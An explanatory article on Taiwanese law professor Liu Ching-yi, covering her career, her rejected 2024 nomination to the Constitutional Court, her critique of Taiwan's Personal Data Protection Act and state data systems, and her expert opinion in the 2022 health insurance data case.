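# Liu Ching-yi on privacy, data protection and AI regulation in Taiwan

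## Who is Liu Ching-yi, and what law does her work start from?

Liu Ching-yi (劉靜怡) is a Taiwanese legal scholar who works on constitutional law, information law and the regulation of technology. She is a professor at National Taiwan University and holds a joint research post at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy. Much of her work concerns the personal data that the Taiwanese state collects about its residents, especially what legal authority an agency needs to collect it and how much control people keep over its later use. She has also argued these questions before the Constitutional Court, as counsel and as an expert. In 2024 the president nominated her to that court, but the legislature rejected the nomination.

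### Career

Liu (2024) writes in *劉靜怡自傳*, a career statement for the nomination, that she earned two law degrees from National Taiwan University and then studied in the United States for almost four years. In her master's thesis in Taipei, she applied the economic analysis of law to the dispute over regional monopolies in cable television, an industry for which the legislature was then drafting a statute. Her supervisor was Lin Tzu-yi, who later became a justice of the Constitutional Court. She passed the examination for judges and prosecutors but gave up that career when she won a government scholarship to study abroad.

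She earned an LL.M., a master's degree in law, at Harvard, where she wrote on human rights under Henry Steiner. She then earned a second LL.M. at the University of Chicago and, in March 1997, a J.S.D., the American research doctorate in law. Her dissertation was on "the regulation of cyberspace", an unusual topic at the time. Lawrence Lessig, then a young pioneer of internet law, supervised it. Liu names him as a model for her scholarship and public engagement.

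She taught communications students at Tamkang University for two years and spent five more at National Central University's institute of industrial economics. In 2004 she joined National Taiwan University's Graduate Institute of National Development, which is part of the college of social sciences, not the law school. She became a full professor there and was the institute's director by 2024. According to Academia Sinica, her joint appointment at its law institute began in 2020. *沈伯洋20年前放棄美高薪？* (Lin, 2026), a Newtalk report from 30 November 2026, still identified her as a professor at the Graduate Institute of National Development but did not mention the directorship, so it is unclear whether she still holds it.

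While teaching, Liu also sat on the executive committee of the Taiwan Association for Human Rights from March 1999 to March 2019, as she disclosed in *健保資料庫釋憲案專家諮詢意見*, her 2022 opinion to the Constitutional Court on health insurance data. The members elected her president for the two years from March 2007. The association campaigns on privacy, among other things, and helped bring several of the cases that made Taiwan's privacy law. Liu's career statement lists her as counsel in three constitutional cases, including the 2005 fingerprint case that her later arguments rest on, and as an expert in several more. She has also served on the Central Election Commission and the government's consumer protection commission.

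Liu Ching-yi is easily confused with Liu Ting-chi (劉定基), whom National Chengchi University lists as a professor with expertise in personal data protection law and who translated the fingerprint ruling into English for the court. TVBS News' *Nominee* (2024), a report on the confirmation hearing, misprints her name as "Liu Yi-ching" beside the correct Chinese characters.

### The nomination to the Constitutional Court

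Taiwan's president nominates the justices of the Constitutional Court, and the parliament, called the Legislative Yuan, confirms them by a majority of all its members. At the end of August 2024, President Lai Ching-te (also known as William Lai) nominated Liu and six others to replace seven justices whose terms were to end on 31 October. The Kuomintang (KMT) and the smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP) together could outvote Lai's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) in the legislature.

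On 24 December 2024 the legislature rejected all seven nominees. Liu received 8 votes in favour and 105 against, the Taipei Times reported, while each of the other six received 51 in favour and 62 against. Confirmation required 57 votes in the 113-seat legislature. The KMT opposed all seven, the TPP backed only Liu, and the DPP backed the other six.

The DPP's choice mattered a great deal in Liu's case. The other six needed opposition votes to pass and did not get them, but Liu had the TPP's eight. If the DPP had also given her the 51 votes it gave each of the others, she would have had 59 and a seat on the court, provided the TPP had held to its position.

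Ker Chien-ming, the DPP's leader in the legislature, said that Liu had insulted the party's legislators and had called former president Tsai Ing-wen and former premier Su Tseng-chang corrupt. "We would rather kill ourselves than vote for Liu," he told reporters. Brian Hioe, writing in the magazine New Bloom, reported that Ker also accused Liu of suggesting that Tsai's doctoral dissertation was fake. These are an opponent's summaries of her remarks, and neither report quotes the originals.

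The TPP gave a different explanation for the DPP's vote, saying the DPP had turned on Liu because she saw "room for improvement" in the Constitutional Court's ruling on amendments that widened the legislature's oversight powers. The opposition disliked that ruling. The TPP said it supported Liu because she was brave enough to take non-partisan positions. Its caucus whip, Huang Kuo-chang, added that justices should be willing to criticise those in power and should respect the legislature's authority.

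The KMT's stated objections were hardly about Liu. Its whip, Fu Kun-chi, called the result a vote of no confidence in Lai and accused the sitting justices of having "castrated" the legislature. He also told the Taipei Times that all the nominees were ineligible and unsuitable. The death penalty played some part. At her hearing on 12 December, Liu had recommended that Taiwan move towards abolition and expressed regret over the court's ruling that year upholding capital punishment for the gravest intentional killings. But the KMT also voted down the one nominee who supported the death penalty, according to *All Justice Nominees Rejected*, a statement by the Taiwan Association for Human Rights that criticised all three parties.

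The association most strongly criticised the DPP's reasoning about Liu. It said the caucus had called for a professional assessment of the nominees, then rejected Liu for her past criticism of the party, including remarks at the hearing about a legislator's claims on mobile phone data. The association had been Liu's own organisation for twenty years, so its judgement of her treatment calls for some caution, but Ker's own words support its main point. Hioe considered whether Ker also wanted to show Lai that he could not simply count on the caucus's support, but reached no conclusion. He also thought the TPP's endorsement might have hurt Liu, a respected figure in the DPP's own political camp, by making her look acceptable to the other side. Lai's office said he regretted the overall result and respected the caucus's autonomy.

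The vote left the court with eight justices, just after the legislature had passed amendments requiring at least ten to take part in a decision. In July 2025 the legislature also rejected the next slate of nominees, as TVBS News' *Legislative vote blocks Taiwan's highest court nominees* (2025) reported. The Constitutional Court's *114年憲判字第1號* (2025) later struck down the ten-justice rule, finding that the legislative process had been seriously flawed and that the rule breached the separation of powers.

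### Interpretation No. 603

Liu's legal arguments start from a ruling of 28 September 2005 on fingerprints. Kuo and Chen (2016), in *Identity Laws and Privacy Protection in a Modern State*, trace the dispute to the late 1990s, when several notorious crimes had frightened the public and tens of thousands of people marched against the government's record on crime. In 1997 the legislature amended the Household Registration Act to require everyone aged fourteen or over to give fingerprints to get a national identity card. The interior minister first defended the measure as a way to restore social order, then said it was for verifying identity and called public order a side benefit.

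Budget limits and technical difficulties delayed the scheme until 2005. By then Taiwan had activists who watched such projects, as a result of a campaign against a multi-purpose "smart" identity card that the government abandoned in 1998. Human rights groups and bar associations formed a coalition against the fingerprint rule. The cabinet had twice asked the legislature to repeal the rule, without success, but defended it in court. Eighty-five legislators petitioned the court, and the first one listed was Lai Ching-te, who later became president and nominated Liu.

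In *J.Y. Interpretation No. 603* (2005), the justices of the Judicial Yuan, the branch of government that includes the Constitutional Court, held that the constitution protects information privacy even though its text does not mention privacy. They defined the right as a person's power to decide whether to disclose personal information, to what extent, when, how and to whom. It also includes a right to know and control how others use the information, and a right to have errors corrected. The state may restrict the right only by a clear statute and in proportion to a public interest. How strictly a court reviews a restriction depends on whether the data are sensitive or easy to combine with other data into a detailed file on a person.

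Fingerprints met that description. Each person's are unique and last for life, and people leave them on whatever they touch, so a database of prints could become the key to a complete file on someone. For a large compulsory fingerprint database the court therefore set out these conditions:

1. A statute must state the purpose of the collection. Otherwise people cannot know in advance why the state wants their data, or check afterwards whether officials kept to that purpose.
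2. The purpose must be a specific and important public interest.
3. The collection must have a close connection with that interest, in its scope and in its manner, and the state must choose a less intrusive means. The Chinese text that the Judicial Yuan (2005) published asks for a close "necessity" as well as a close "connection" (密切之必要性與關聯性).
4. The law must expressly forbid use of the data for anything other than the statutory purpose.
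5. The authorities must keep the data accurate and secure by methods that keep up with current technology, and must add organisational and procedural safeguards.

The fingerprint rule failed the first step of the justices' review because the Household Registration Act gave no purpose for collecting the prints. The justices still considered the purposes the cabinet had offered in court. Fingerprints could do little to stop the use of forged or stolen cards, since the new card could not store them and the government had no plan to let anyone check prints against the database in daily life. Photographs and the card's other security features could prevent this. Officials had produced no figures on how often false applications happened, and they would still need other records to confirm the identity of the person giving the prints.

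The remaining purpose was to identify lost people with dementia, unconscious patients and unknown bodies. The cabinet counted 2,796 elderly people with dementia in care institutions who had got lost, and about 200 unidentified bodies a year. The court accepted that identifying them was an important interest, but found it disproportionate to fingerprint every citizen over fourteen and expose them all to the risk of leaks. It also gave no weight to the cabinet's claim that about 80 percent of the public approved, partly because the cabinet had not supplied the survey materials.

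Kuo and Chen classify the majority's approach as intermediate scrutiny, a middle level of judicial strictness. Justice Lin Tzu-yi agreed with the outcome in his concurring opinion, *釋字第603號解釋協同意見書*, but by Kuo and Chen's account he wanted the strictest level. He argued that computers can assemble pieces of non-secret information into a profile of a person, so the old distinction between public and private facts no longer offers much protection. Lin had supervised Liu's master's thesis, and she too would ask the court for strict review in 2022.

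The scope of the ruling is debatable. As written, the court's five conditions concern fingerprints, but Liu treats them as the constitutional minimum for any large state database of sensitive personal data. Much of her later criticism depends on that reading.

### The data protection statute and statutory reservation

Taiwan already had a data protection statute when the court ruled, the Computer-Processed Personal Data Protection Act, enacted in 1995. It covered only data that public bodies and certain private ones processed by computer. In the fingerprint case, the cabinet argued that this statute's rules on handling data made up for any vagueness in the Household Registration Act, but the court still struck down the fingerprint rule.

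In 2010 the legislature rewrote the statute and renamed it the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA). The new version was no longer limited to computer processing, and it applied to private persons and organisations in general. Most of the act took effect in 2012, but the government did not bring Article 6, a special rule for sensitive data, into force at that time. The legislature revised that article in December 2015, and it took effect in March 2016.

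Article 6, in the version Liu examined in 2022, bars the collection, processing and use of data on medical records, medical treatment, genetics, sex life, health examinations and criminal records. One exception lets public agencies and research institutions use such data for statistics or research on medicine, public health or crime prevention, if nobody can identify the individual from the data. Article 16 lets public agencies use other personal data only as far as their statutory duties require and only for the purpose for which they collected it. Its exceptions include statistics and research in the public interest. Use for a purpose other than the original one is called secondary use (目的外利用).

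These provisions rest on a more general constitutional rule, statutory reservation (法律保留), under which the state may restrict people's rights only on the basis of a statute. An agency cannot give itself that power by issuing a regulation or an internal guideline. Taiwanese lawyers also distinguish organic statutes (組織法), which set up an agency and list its duties, from authorising statutes (行為法), which empower the agency to take a given kind of action towards people. Liu cites an earlier ruling, Interpretation No. 535 of 2001 on police searches, for the principle that an agency needs an authorising statute before it exercises power over anyone.

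Suppose the legislature passes an organic statute that creates a transport agency and makes it responsible for road safety. That statute would not entitle the agency to demand the location history of every driver's phone, however useful the records might be for preventing accidents. The agency would need an authorising statute that lets it collect location records. Under the 2005 conditions, as Liu reads them, the authorising statute would also have to name the purpose and forbid other uses.

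The distinction matters for the PDPA because many of the act's permissions depend on an agency's "statutory duties". If a line in an organic statute is enough to create such a duty, an agency with a broad remit can collect and reuse data broadly. Taiwan's administrative courts accepted that reading in the litigation over health insurance data, but Liu considers it a serious misunderstanding of both the PDPA and Interpretation No. 603.

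## What does she think is wrong with Taiwan's data protection law and state data systems?

Liu has criticised the PDPA since the legislature passed it in 2010. The title of her review that year in the Taiwan Law Review calls the act "not really progressive" legislation (不算進步的立法).

In *Privacy Perils of Open Data and Data Sharing* (2021), published in the Washington International Law Journal, Liu and two doctoral students in the United States, Wei-Ping Li and Yun-Pu Tu, argued that the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) has made privacy in Taiwan worse. They examined open data, meaning official datasets published for anyone to reuse, and data sharing between agencies and companies. Taiwan came first in the Global Open Data Index in 2015, and by November 2020 its national portal held 47,747 datasets. But the cabinet's operating rules for open data contained only two items on privacy, so agencies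 mostly relied on the PDPA to justify their practices. In a 2017 survey cited in the paper, more than 80 percent of civil servants thought the law inadequate for their open data work.

### Four objections to the act

Article 6, the special rule for sensitive data, did not take effect at first because businesses said they could not comply with it. Liu and colleagues argue that the 2015 amendment of the act increased the risk to privacy. The change they describe is that collectors no longer needed written consent, except for sensitive data. This weakened protection for ordinary data, but they do not identify a safeguard for sensitive data that the amendment removed. The Ministry of Justice said the change would reduce the burden on agencies and save companies money, while the Taiwan Association for Human Rights accused the ministry of trading away people's privacy for the convenience of data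 collectors.

Liu had attacked the change to Article 6 more directly in a May 2014 opinion piece for the Taipei Times. She wrote that the legislature had recently approved a ministry proposal "greatly relaxing" the standards for sensitive data, and that its sponsors cited commercial use and "added value". In her view, this cancelled the protection the act was supposed to give. The legislature did not pass the final revision of Article 6 until December 2015, so she was probably describing an earlier stage of the bill.

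The second objection concerns de-identification, the removal of details that reveal whom a record describes. The research exceptions in Articles 6 and 16 depend on it. Under the act's enforcement rules, agencies must replace data with codes, or delete or partly conceal names, until nobody can "directly" identify the person. Liu and colleagues point out that this wording is unclear. It could mean that a reader must be unable to recognise the person at first glance, or that nobody must be able to do so even by combining the record with other datasets. The difference matters because a coded record is usually only pseudonymised, and someone who knows a patient's birth date and hospital may still be able to identify the patient. The act's definition of personal data covers information that identifies someone indirectly, so a test of direct identification looks too weak.

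The act is also vague about who must de-identify the data. It requires that the data be unidentifiable either after the provider processes them or when the collector discloses them. Liu and her co-authors fear that each side could leave the task to the other.

They object that people have little say over their data, either before or after collection. An agency or company can often proceed without consent by invoking the public interest, academic research or assistance to a government agency. After collection, as they read Article 11, people can demand that a collector delete their data or stop using it only when the purpose of collection has ended or the retention period has expired. The PDPA therefore has no general opt-out right. Under Article 3, people cannot waive in advance the right to demand an end to collection, processing or use, but the article covers rights exercised "in accordance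 with this act", so its force depends on conditions elsewhere in the statute.

The PDPA uses "public interest" as an exception throughout but never defines it. Under Article 16, an agency that collected data for one purpose can use them for another if this is necessary to further the public interest. Liu and her co-authors, citing her 2010 article, write that legislators foresaw disputes over the term but, instead of defining it, passed a resolution asking the Ministry of Justice to do so in the enforcement rules after consulting experts and civil society. Liu and her co-authors say the ministry had still not responded in 2021.

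They believe that officials and judges have since confused a public purpose with a public interest. Almost anything an agency does has some public purpose, but they say the courts have not carefully examined whether a particular use of data brings a benefit important enough to override privacy. They add that Taiwanese governments have often justified policing people in the name of social order or administrative efficiency, which makes an open-ended exception riskier.

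### Motorway tolls

In 2004 the transport ministry commissioned a private company, Far Eastern Electronic Toll Collection, to build an electronic toll system and run it for twenty years before handing it over to the state. The system had replaced every toll booth by 2013. It records when and where a vehicle travels, how far it goes and how much the driver pays. In January 2020 about 88 percent of registered vehicles carried the company's e-Tag, and cameras read the number plates of the rest. The company therefore held travel records for every vehicle on the motorways, and Liu and colleagues describe several attempts to use these records for purposes other than collecting tolls.

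In 2013 the company began charging third parties for e-Tag data they used for their own purposes, but it withdrew the policy after the public criticized it and the Freeway Bureau, which supervised the company, disapproved. A year later, the Criminal Investigation Bureau demanded travel records, number plates and video images, including those of people it did not suspect of any crime. The company refused at first and asked the Ministry of Justice for a legal opinion. It then agreed to let the police see the data if prosecutors had approved their requests.

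In 2015 the Freeway Bureau put toll data online for anyone to download. It relied on the public interest exception in Article 16, saying that people could use the data to understand traffic patterns and plan transport better. It also said it did not need drivers' consent because it had removed the number plates. The authors answer that the state had collected the data to charge tolls, that it could not check what anonymous users around the world did with them, and that a company could use them to build a traffic app purely for profit. The last point is weak on its own, since a profitable app can still help the public.

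Their objection to the de-identification is stronger. The published data still showed where each journey began and ended and when it took place. On a quiet road at night, those details might fit only one car, and a neighbour who saw it leave could look up where it went. Liu and her co-authors call this a theoretical possibility and report no case of it.

The wording of Article 16 makes their case stronger than they suggest. They treat de-identification as a condition of secondary use in general, but in the text they quote, it applies to the exception for statistics and academic research and not to the separate public interest exception. An agency that relies on the public interest, as the Freeway Bureau did, could argue that this article did not require it to remove the number plates at all.

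In one of their examples, the motor vehicles office in Hsinchu used images from the toll system to fine people for driving on the hard shoulder. In 2017 the Hsinchu District Court ruled that the images could not serve as evidence, because the office had used them for something unrelated to tolls and without the drivers' consent. The authors present the case as a sign of how ambiguous "public interest" is. But the court enforced the limit on secondary use, which suggests that the PDPA can restrain an agency when a judge reads the exception narrowly, though a driver cannot know in advance how a judge will read it.

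In *監視科技設備與交通違規執法*, an article on surveillance equipment in traffic enforcement, Liu also examined the police powers and road traffic statutes behind cameras and speed detectors, and the privacy and due process questions these devices raise.

### COVID-19 surveillance

Early in 2020 Taiwan's health insurance agency linked its medical database to the immigration agency's travel records to help doctors recognise possible infections quickly. A doctor who checked a patient's insurance card could then see whether the patient had recently been in Wuhan. The system later also covered Japan, South Korea and other places with growing outbreaks. Liu and colleagues describe how ten dentists turned away a woman with toothache who had visited Hokkaido. The system also missed some infected sailors who came back from Palau that April and visited clinics, where the checks showed no foreign travel.

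The sailors' case is weak support for a privacy argument because, although it shows that the linked records were unreliable, an official could respond by linking the navy's records too. The case of the woman with toothache is better evidence that sharing data causes harm, because the dentists had correct information and used it to refuse her care.

The police had a much larger system, M-Police, which combined 31 databases from six agencies and let officers search for people, vehicles, places, photographs and videos. In February 2020 they used it to find an undocumented Indonesian carer who had looked after an infected patient in hospital and who became Taiwan's 32nd confirmed case. The authorities then told the press where she had been and released camera images of her on buses and trains. Liu and her co-authors object that officials collected and revealed far more than they needed. The publicity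 is easier to condemn than the collection, since health officials could have traced her contacts without publicising her journeys.

The communications regulator had five telephone companies set up an "electronic fence" for people in quarantine. If a person's phone left the quarantine address, the system sent a text message to that person, local officials and the police, who then went to check. Anyone who had broken quarantine faced a heavy penalty. The regulator said the system complied with the law. The authors ask whether such tracking would become normal after the emergency, as they say security measures in the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

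They also discuss an app that used Bluetooth to record when phones came close together. It was considerably milder than the other measures because use was voluntary, the phone stored coded identifiers for up to 28 days, and the health authorities uploaded an infected person's data only with consent. Liu and her co-authors still group it with the other measures as a possible threat to privacy and give these differences little weight.

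The legal basis for the compulsory measures was weak. The Communicable Disease Control Act and a special act on COVID-19 allowed the government to take "other necessary measures". The authors side with Taiwanese scholars of public health law who doubt that this phrase covers linking databases and analysing surveillance data. Others they cite complain that neither the Communicable Disease Control Act nor the PDPA defines how officials may use, transfer and share the data. This is the problem of statutory reservation again. Liu reads Interpretation No. 603 as requiring the law to name a purpose and forbid other uses, and a catch-all clause does neither.

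Governments have a reasonable case for such clauses early in a pandemic, because legislators cannot list every measure against a new virus, but the case weakens with time. By May 2021, more than a year into the pandemic, the legislature could have written specific rules. That month, the epidemic command centre was working with telephone companies to mark certain people as "high-risk" on their health insurance cards, and hospitals did not know whether to admit or transfer these people.

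The three authors accept that the measures had some effect in controlling the disease, and Taiwan had recorded only 1,057 cases and 11 deaths by April 2021. But they argue that the country could have protected public health without widespread surveillance. They do not estimate how many infections a less intrusive system would have prevented, so their argument is more about what the law should permit than about what worked.

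### Remedies

Liu and colleagues want agencies and companies to assess the privacy risks before they release any data and to keep monitoring them afterwards. They suggest a privacy office or advisory committee to help decide how far to de-identify a dataset and how to weigh the public interest against privacy. They also propose these changes to the PDPA:

- The act should state who is responsible for de-identification and set different requirements for different kinds of data.
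- It should specify what consent each kind of dataset requires, and give people a way to opt out.
- It should guide decisions about the public interest, for example with a balancing test.

They draw their models from abroad. American health privacy rules define two ways to de-identify data, and in some Canadian provinces research ethics boards decide whether the public interest in a health study justifies disclosure. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also permits secondary use for research without consent, but requires safeguards such as collecting no more data than necessary. For outbreaks, the authors suggest publishing less precise locations of infected people, which would have revealed less about the Indonesian carer.

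The de-identification proposals are easier to put into practice than the opt-out proposal. Liu and her co-authors do not say whether people could withdraw from every secondary use or only some, or what would happen if so many withdrew that a dataset lost its value. A balancing test would also leave much to judges, whose balancing the authors criticise, but it would at least require a court to explain which public interest it had found and why that interest outweighed privacy.

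Liu's article on responses to the GDPR, *淺談GDPR的國際衝擊及其可能因應之道*, gave the government a more practical reason to act. Taiwan wanted an "adequacy" decision, by which the EU recognises that another country protects personal data well enough. Liu wrote that the government seemed to have ignored the international trend for years and announced this aim only when the GDPR took effect in 2018. She recommended studying how countries such as Japan had negotiated with the EU, partly because it could help Taiwan rework its own law.

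### The digital identity card

The interior ministry planned to replace paper identity cards with a compulsory chip card, the New eID, from July 2021. Liu objected that people would leave "digital footprints" by using the card, and that enough of these would show how a person lives. A clerk can check a paper card without keeping a record, but a chip reader can log who presented the card, where and when.

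In the conference slides *Road to Digital Totalitarianism*, Liu (2020) compared other countries' limits on such records. In Japan, only public bodies and those acting for them may use the personal number, and only for welfare, tax and disaster response. Germany in principle forbids using the identity card to retrieve personal data automatically. Belgium requires prior authorisation to keep data after reading a card to identify someone. Liu also gave examples of people monitoring the state. Japan lets them see a log of how officials have used their data, and Estonia has a similar "data tracker".

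The title is much more alarming than the slides, which mostly list legal safeguards in democracies that issue such cards or numbers. The slides give stronger support to a demand for a special statute than to a prediction of totalitarian rule.

Liu also belonged to the Academia Sinica working group that published *數位時代下的國民身分證與身分識別政策建議書* on 2 November 2020. The report, which presents the group's collective findings, called for an immediate halt to the card. The group accepted that the ministry could not watch people in real time through the card's digital certificate, because services would check it offline. But whoever read the chip would still hold a record, and the PDPA had no special rule for such records.

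The ministry relied on its power under the Household Registration Act to decide the format of identity cards. The group replied that this power did not cover a format that exposed people to new risks of surveillance. It also regarded the high-resolution photograph on the chip as biometric data, since facial recognition software could use it to identify a person. It therefore applied the conditions the court had set for fingerprints in 2005. It wanted people to be able to refuse the chip or switch it off, unless the ministry could show that the chip was necessary for its legal tasks.

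The government defended the new identity card partly as a way to keep up with other countries. Li Meng-yen, the cabinet's secretary-general, told reporters that 128 countries used chip or digital identity cards, the Taipei Times (2020) reported. He also said that Taiwan already had chips in its passports and health insurance cards, and that people could choose whether to link the new card to their digital certificate. The number of countries using such cards does not address Liu's point about the laws some of them had passed to control the cards' use.

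The places chosen for a trial suspended it in January 2021. According to the Control Yuan (監察院), the state's investigative watchdog, Premier Su Tseng-chang announced on 21 January that the project would resume only once a special law was in place. This met the critics' demand for a statute first but did not commit the government to the limits they wanted.

### Online speech and communications surveillance

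Liu's 2014 article in the Taipei Times also discussed freedom on the internet. The cabinet said it wanted citizens to take part in policymaking online, yet prosecutors and police were using the Criminal Code against people who criticised the government there. Liu called this "Internet martial law" and said it was meant to frighten people into censoring themselves. She connected it with the data disputes because she saw both as the state abandoning citizens' basic rights. The article is polemical. She named no prosecuted commentator and gave no figures, so it records her view of the police campaign but does not establish its scale.

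Liu's *Surveillance and Democratic Supervision* (2017) examines how democracies should oversee the interception of communications. It compares disputes in the United States with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires government interference with privacy to be "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society". Liu found that the court often concentrated on the legal basis and gave less attention to necessity. She worried that governments could then respond by passing a statute that left the surveillance much as it was.

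The special laws she demands in Taiwan, for the identity card and for tracking people in an epidemic, raise the same worry. They could satisfy statutory reservation and still authorise too much, unless the courts also asked whether the state needed the data.

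## Why did she tell the Constitutional Court that research use of health insurance data was unconstitutional?

Taiwan's compulsory health insurance began in 1995 and covered more than 99.9 percent of the population by 2014. Clinics and hospitals send diagnosis and treatment records to the insurer, the National Health Insurance Administration, to claim payment. According to a Taipei Times editorial (2022), the National Health Research Institute began building a database of these records in 1998, and researchers gained access to files from it in 2000.

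According to the Taiwan Association for Human Rights (2022), the association and two other groups discovered in 2012 that the insurer was using the records for purposes other than insurance. Seven people asked the insurer to stop giving their records to third parties, and it refused. After losing in the administrative courts, they petitioned for a constitutional ruling in December 2017.

The Constitutional Court appointed Liu and three other legal scholars to advise it. In her opinion of 18 April 2022, Liu disclosed that two of the applicants had once worked in the association's secretariat and that a third still did. She added that she had not worked with the parties and had taken no money from anyone for the opinion. Liu has long been involved with the association herself, so it makes sense to read her arguments alongside the agencies' replies.

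### Strict scrutiny

The insurer collects medical claims to run the insurance scheme, so passing them to researchers is secondary use. Liu called this use compulsory because patients could not refuse beforehand or withdraw afterwards. She asked the court to apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that it is pursuing a very important public interest and that its means are closely or directly connected with that interest.

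The court had applied a middle level of review to fingerprints in 2005, but earlier in 2022 it had applied strict scrutiny to compulsory blood tests for drivers. Liu argued that the insurance database restricted privacy more than either measure. The PDPA listed medical records as sensitive data but did not list fingerprints. Patients did not know who was using their records, whereas drivers knew when their blood was taken. The database also covered almost everyone from birth to death. Nobody could opt out, and records stayed in it after death. She conceded that the drivers' case involved criminal punishment, which might partly explain the court's strictness.

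The health ministry and the National Development Council, which was then responsible for the PDPA, asked for lenient review. They argued that agencies have varied duties and need room to decide what protection suits each case. This is a fair argument for flexibility in a general statute, but this case concerned one database whose size and contents the agencies already knew.

At the hearing on 26 April, a justice asked Liu where a "large-scale" database begins, and whether an extract of two million records would count. According to the hearing transcript, she replied that "large-scale" referred to the database, not to each study that draws on it. She gave no threshold, though a threshold matters little for a database that covers the whole population.

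### The statutory basis

Liu based her argument about statutory reservation on Interpretation No. 603. Taiwan already had a data protection statute when the court demanded a specific law for a fingerprint database, so she concluded that the PDPA could not be a sufficient basis for a large database either.

The National Health Insurance Act was the obvious place for such a law, but its Article 79 only referred the storage and use of the data to the PDPA. The agencies relied on their organic statutes for the "statutory duties" that the PDPA mentions. Liu objected that people could not learn from any of these laws who could reuse their medical records, or for what purpose.

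The insurer replied in its brief that the organic statutes only defined its duties, while its power to share data came from the PDPA, an act of the legislature. It argued that if every use needed its own authorising statute, all the PDPA's exceptions would be meaningless except the one for uses "expressly provided by law". It also argued that the earlier ruling on police searches was different because officers in that case had physically stopped and searched people.

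This is a good argument about what the legislature meant by the PDPA, but it does not show that the constitution allows such a loose arrangement. One of the duties the insurer cited was "other matters" concerning health insurance, from which a patient can learn almost nothing. The applicants' lawyer warned at the hearing that, by the same reasoning, the financial regulator could collect everyone's bank account data by citing its organic statute.

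### What "cannot identify a specific person" means

Liu had already criticised the PDPA's rules on de-identification in 2021. In her opinion to the court, she added that the enforcement rules contradict themselves by listing codes and anonymity side by side. A coded record is still personal data, but the PDPA does not cover an anonymised record because it has permanently lost its link to the patient. If the de-identification clause requires anonymised data, it therefore has nothing to regulate. If codes are enough, someone may still be able to identify the patient.

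She also criticised guidance from the Ministry of Justice. The guidance required that nobody be identifiable, even indirectly, yet it let an agency hand over fully identifiable records if the researcher published results that identified no one. The insurer's lawyer told the court that the insurer never handed over such records.

The agencies replied mainly on practical grounds. The ministry's lawyer said at the hearing that researchers could not follow patients over several years or compare cancer survival if the links were completely cut. He added that about 43 percent of the academic work using the ministry's data centre concerned cancer. A lawyer for the National Development Council said that the drafters of the rules had used "anonymity" to mean removing a person's name. The council now read the clause as requiring roughly pseudonymisation, so that an ordinary person could not easily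 work out whose data it was.

Liu accepted that some important research needs data that researchers can link. But the council's explanation supports her complaint about clarity, since few readers would guess that "cannot identify" meant "cannot easily identify".

The insurer's safeguards were stronger than the wording of the law. According to its brief, it encrypted identifying fields twice, used a different key for each project and let researchers take away only statistical results, with no group smaller than five. It also commissioned a study from Academia Sinica, in which the coding system passed 97.4 percent of the items in a randomness test, but the Academia Sinica researchers warned that this did not prove the system was secure.

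### Research and the right to leave

Liu accepted that research is a legitimate aim, but she denied that it takes priority over every other constitutional value. Academic freedom protects a scholar's choice of subject, analysis and publication. The court had never held that academic freedom also obliges the state to give scholars data, and Liu doubted that it does. She wanted the legislature to distinguish kinds of research by their importance to the public, and to compel participation only when a study was exceptionally important or urgent.

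The insurer cited nearly 7,000 academic publications based on the data. One was a 2012 study in the medical journal JAMA, which found that antiviral drugs lowered the risk of liver cancer in hepatitis B patients after liver surgery. The insurer said the finding helped persuade it to pay for such drugs. Another of its representatives, the law professor Lee Chung-hsi, objected at the hearing that ethics committees already reviewed research and that a further public-interest test would obstruct it. The publications show that the database is valuable, but they don't show how much of that value would be lost if some patients withdrew.

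One administrative court had reasoned that because the law limited prior consent, it should also limit later withdrawal. Liu answered that one restriction does not imply the other. Letting people withdraw later would intrude on them less than giving them no choice, and researchers would not have to ask everyone first. She accepted that withdrawals could make some samples incomplete, but said the state had to prove that this would distort the results and that no other method would work.

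The agencies feared that people who withdrew would still benefit from research based on other people's records, and that the remaining sample would no longer represent the population. The ministry's lawyer cited an American study of a heart disease database that found bias even when only 3.2 percent of patients refused to take part. Lee added that in a small area, a few withdrawals could hide a link between air pollution and disease, and that a polluter could pay sick residents to withdraw.

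Justice Chan Sen-lin asked what evidence the agencies had that withdrawals would ruin research in general. The ministry's lawyer cited the heart disease study again, along with a British example, and asked for more time to study the effects. This evidence supports exceptions for particular studies more than a complete ban on withdrawal. The agencies also disagreed about the existing law. The National Development Council's lawyer said that courts could already allow withdrawal in a suitable case, but the ministry could not say what conditions it would accept.

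### Her reading of the GDPR

Both sides claimed support from the EU's GDPR, which treats research as compatible with the purpose for which an organisation first collected the data. Liu argued that compatibility does not itself provide a legal basis. On her reading, a public body that compels people to take part needs a legal basis under Article 6, such as a public task defined by statute, and, for health data, an exception under Article 9. It must also apply the safeguards in Article 89, which can include pseudonymisation but do not replace the other requirements.

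She relied on a 2021 document from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. She also pointed out that EU legislators had deleted a provision that would have made research a legal basis in its own right. Recital 50, in the GDPR's preamble, is hard to reconcile with her reading because it provides that a compatible further use needs no separate legal basis.

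Her case for an opt-out relied on Article 21 of the GDPR, which lets people object to uses based on a public task or on legitimate interests, unless the organisation shows compelling grounds to continue. But Article 21 has a separate rule for research, which Liu mentions only in passing, and it doesn't let people object if the research is necessary for a task in the public interest. Article 89 also lets EU countries restrict this right to object for research, as Lee noted at the hearing. The GDPR therefore supports her demand for a specific statute better than her demand for an opt-out.

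### Notification

People can opt out of a secondary use only if they know about it. The PDPA requires agencies to give people certain information when collecting data, but Liu found no duty to tell them about a later secondary use unless the agency needed their consent. Article 13 of the GDPR requires an organisation that collected data directly from people to inform them before using it for a new purpose. An organisation that obtained the data elsewhere may publish a general notice if contacting each person would take disproportionate effort.

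Liu wanted a risk assessment, a public notice and an opportunity to comment before the insurer released the data. She did not ask the insurer to write to every patient about every study. The insurer's lawyer said at the hearing that it listed approved studies on its website but kept pending applications confidential to protect researchers' ideas. Patients could therefore learn about a study only after the insurer had approved it.

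### The judgment

Liu (2022) wrote in her hearing slides, *會台字第13769號憲法訴訟諮詢意見*, that research use of the data was obviously unconstitutional and that the case was not difficult. The court only partly agreed in Judgment 111-Hsien-Pan-13 of 12 August 2022.

| Issue | Liu's opinion | The court's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Level of review | Strict | Strict |
| PDPA research clause | Unclear and disproportionate | Constitutional |
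| Statutory basis in the insurance law | Missing | Missing, therefore unconstitutional |
| Opt-out right | Required | Required, with exceptions set by statute |
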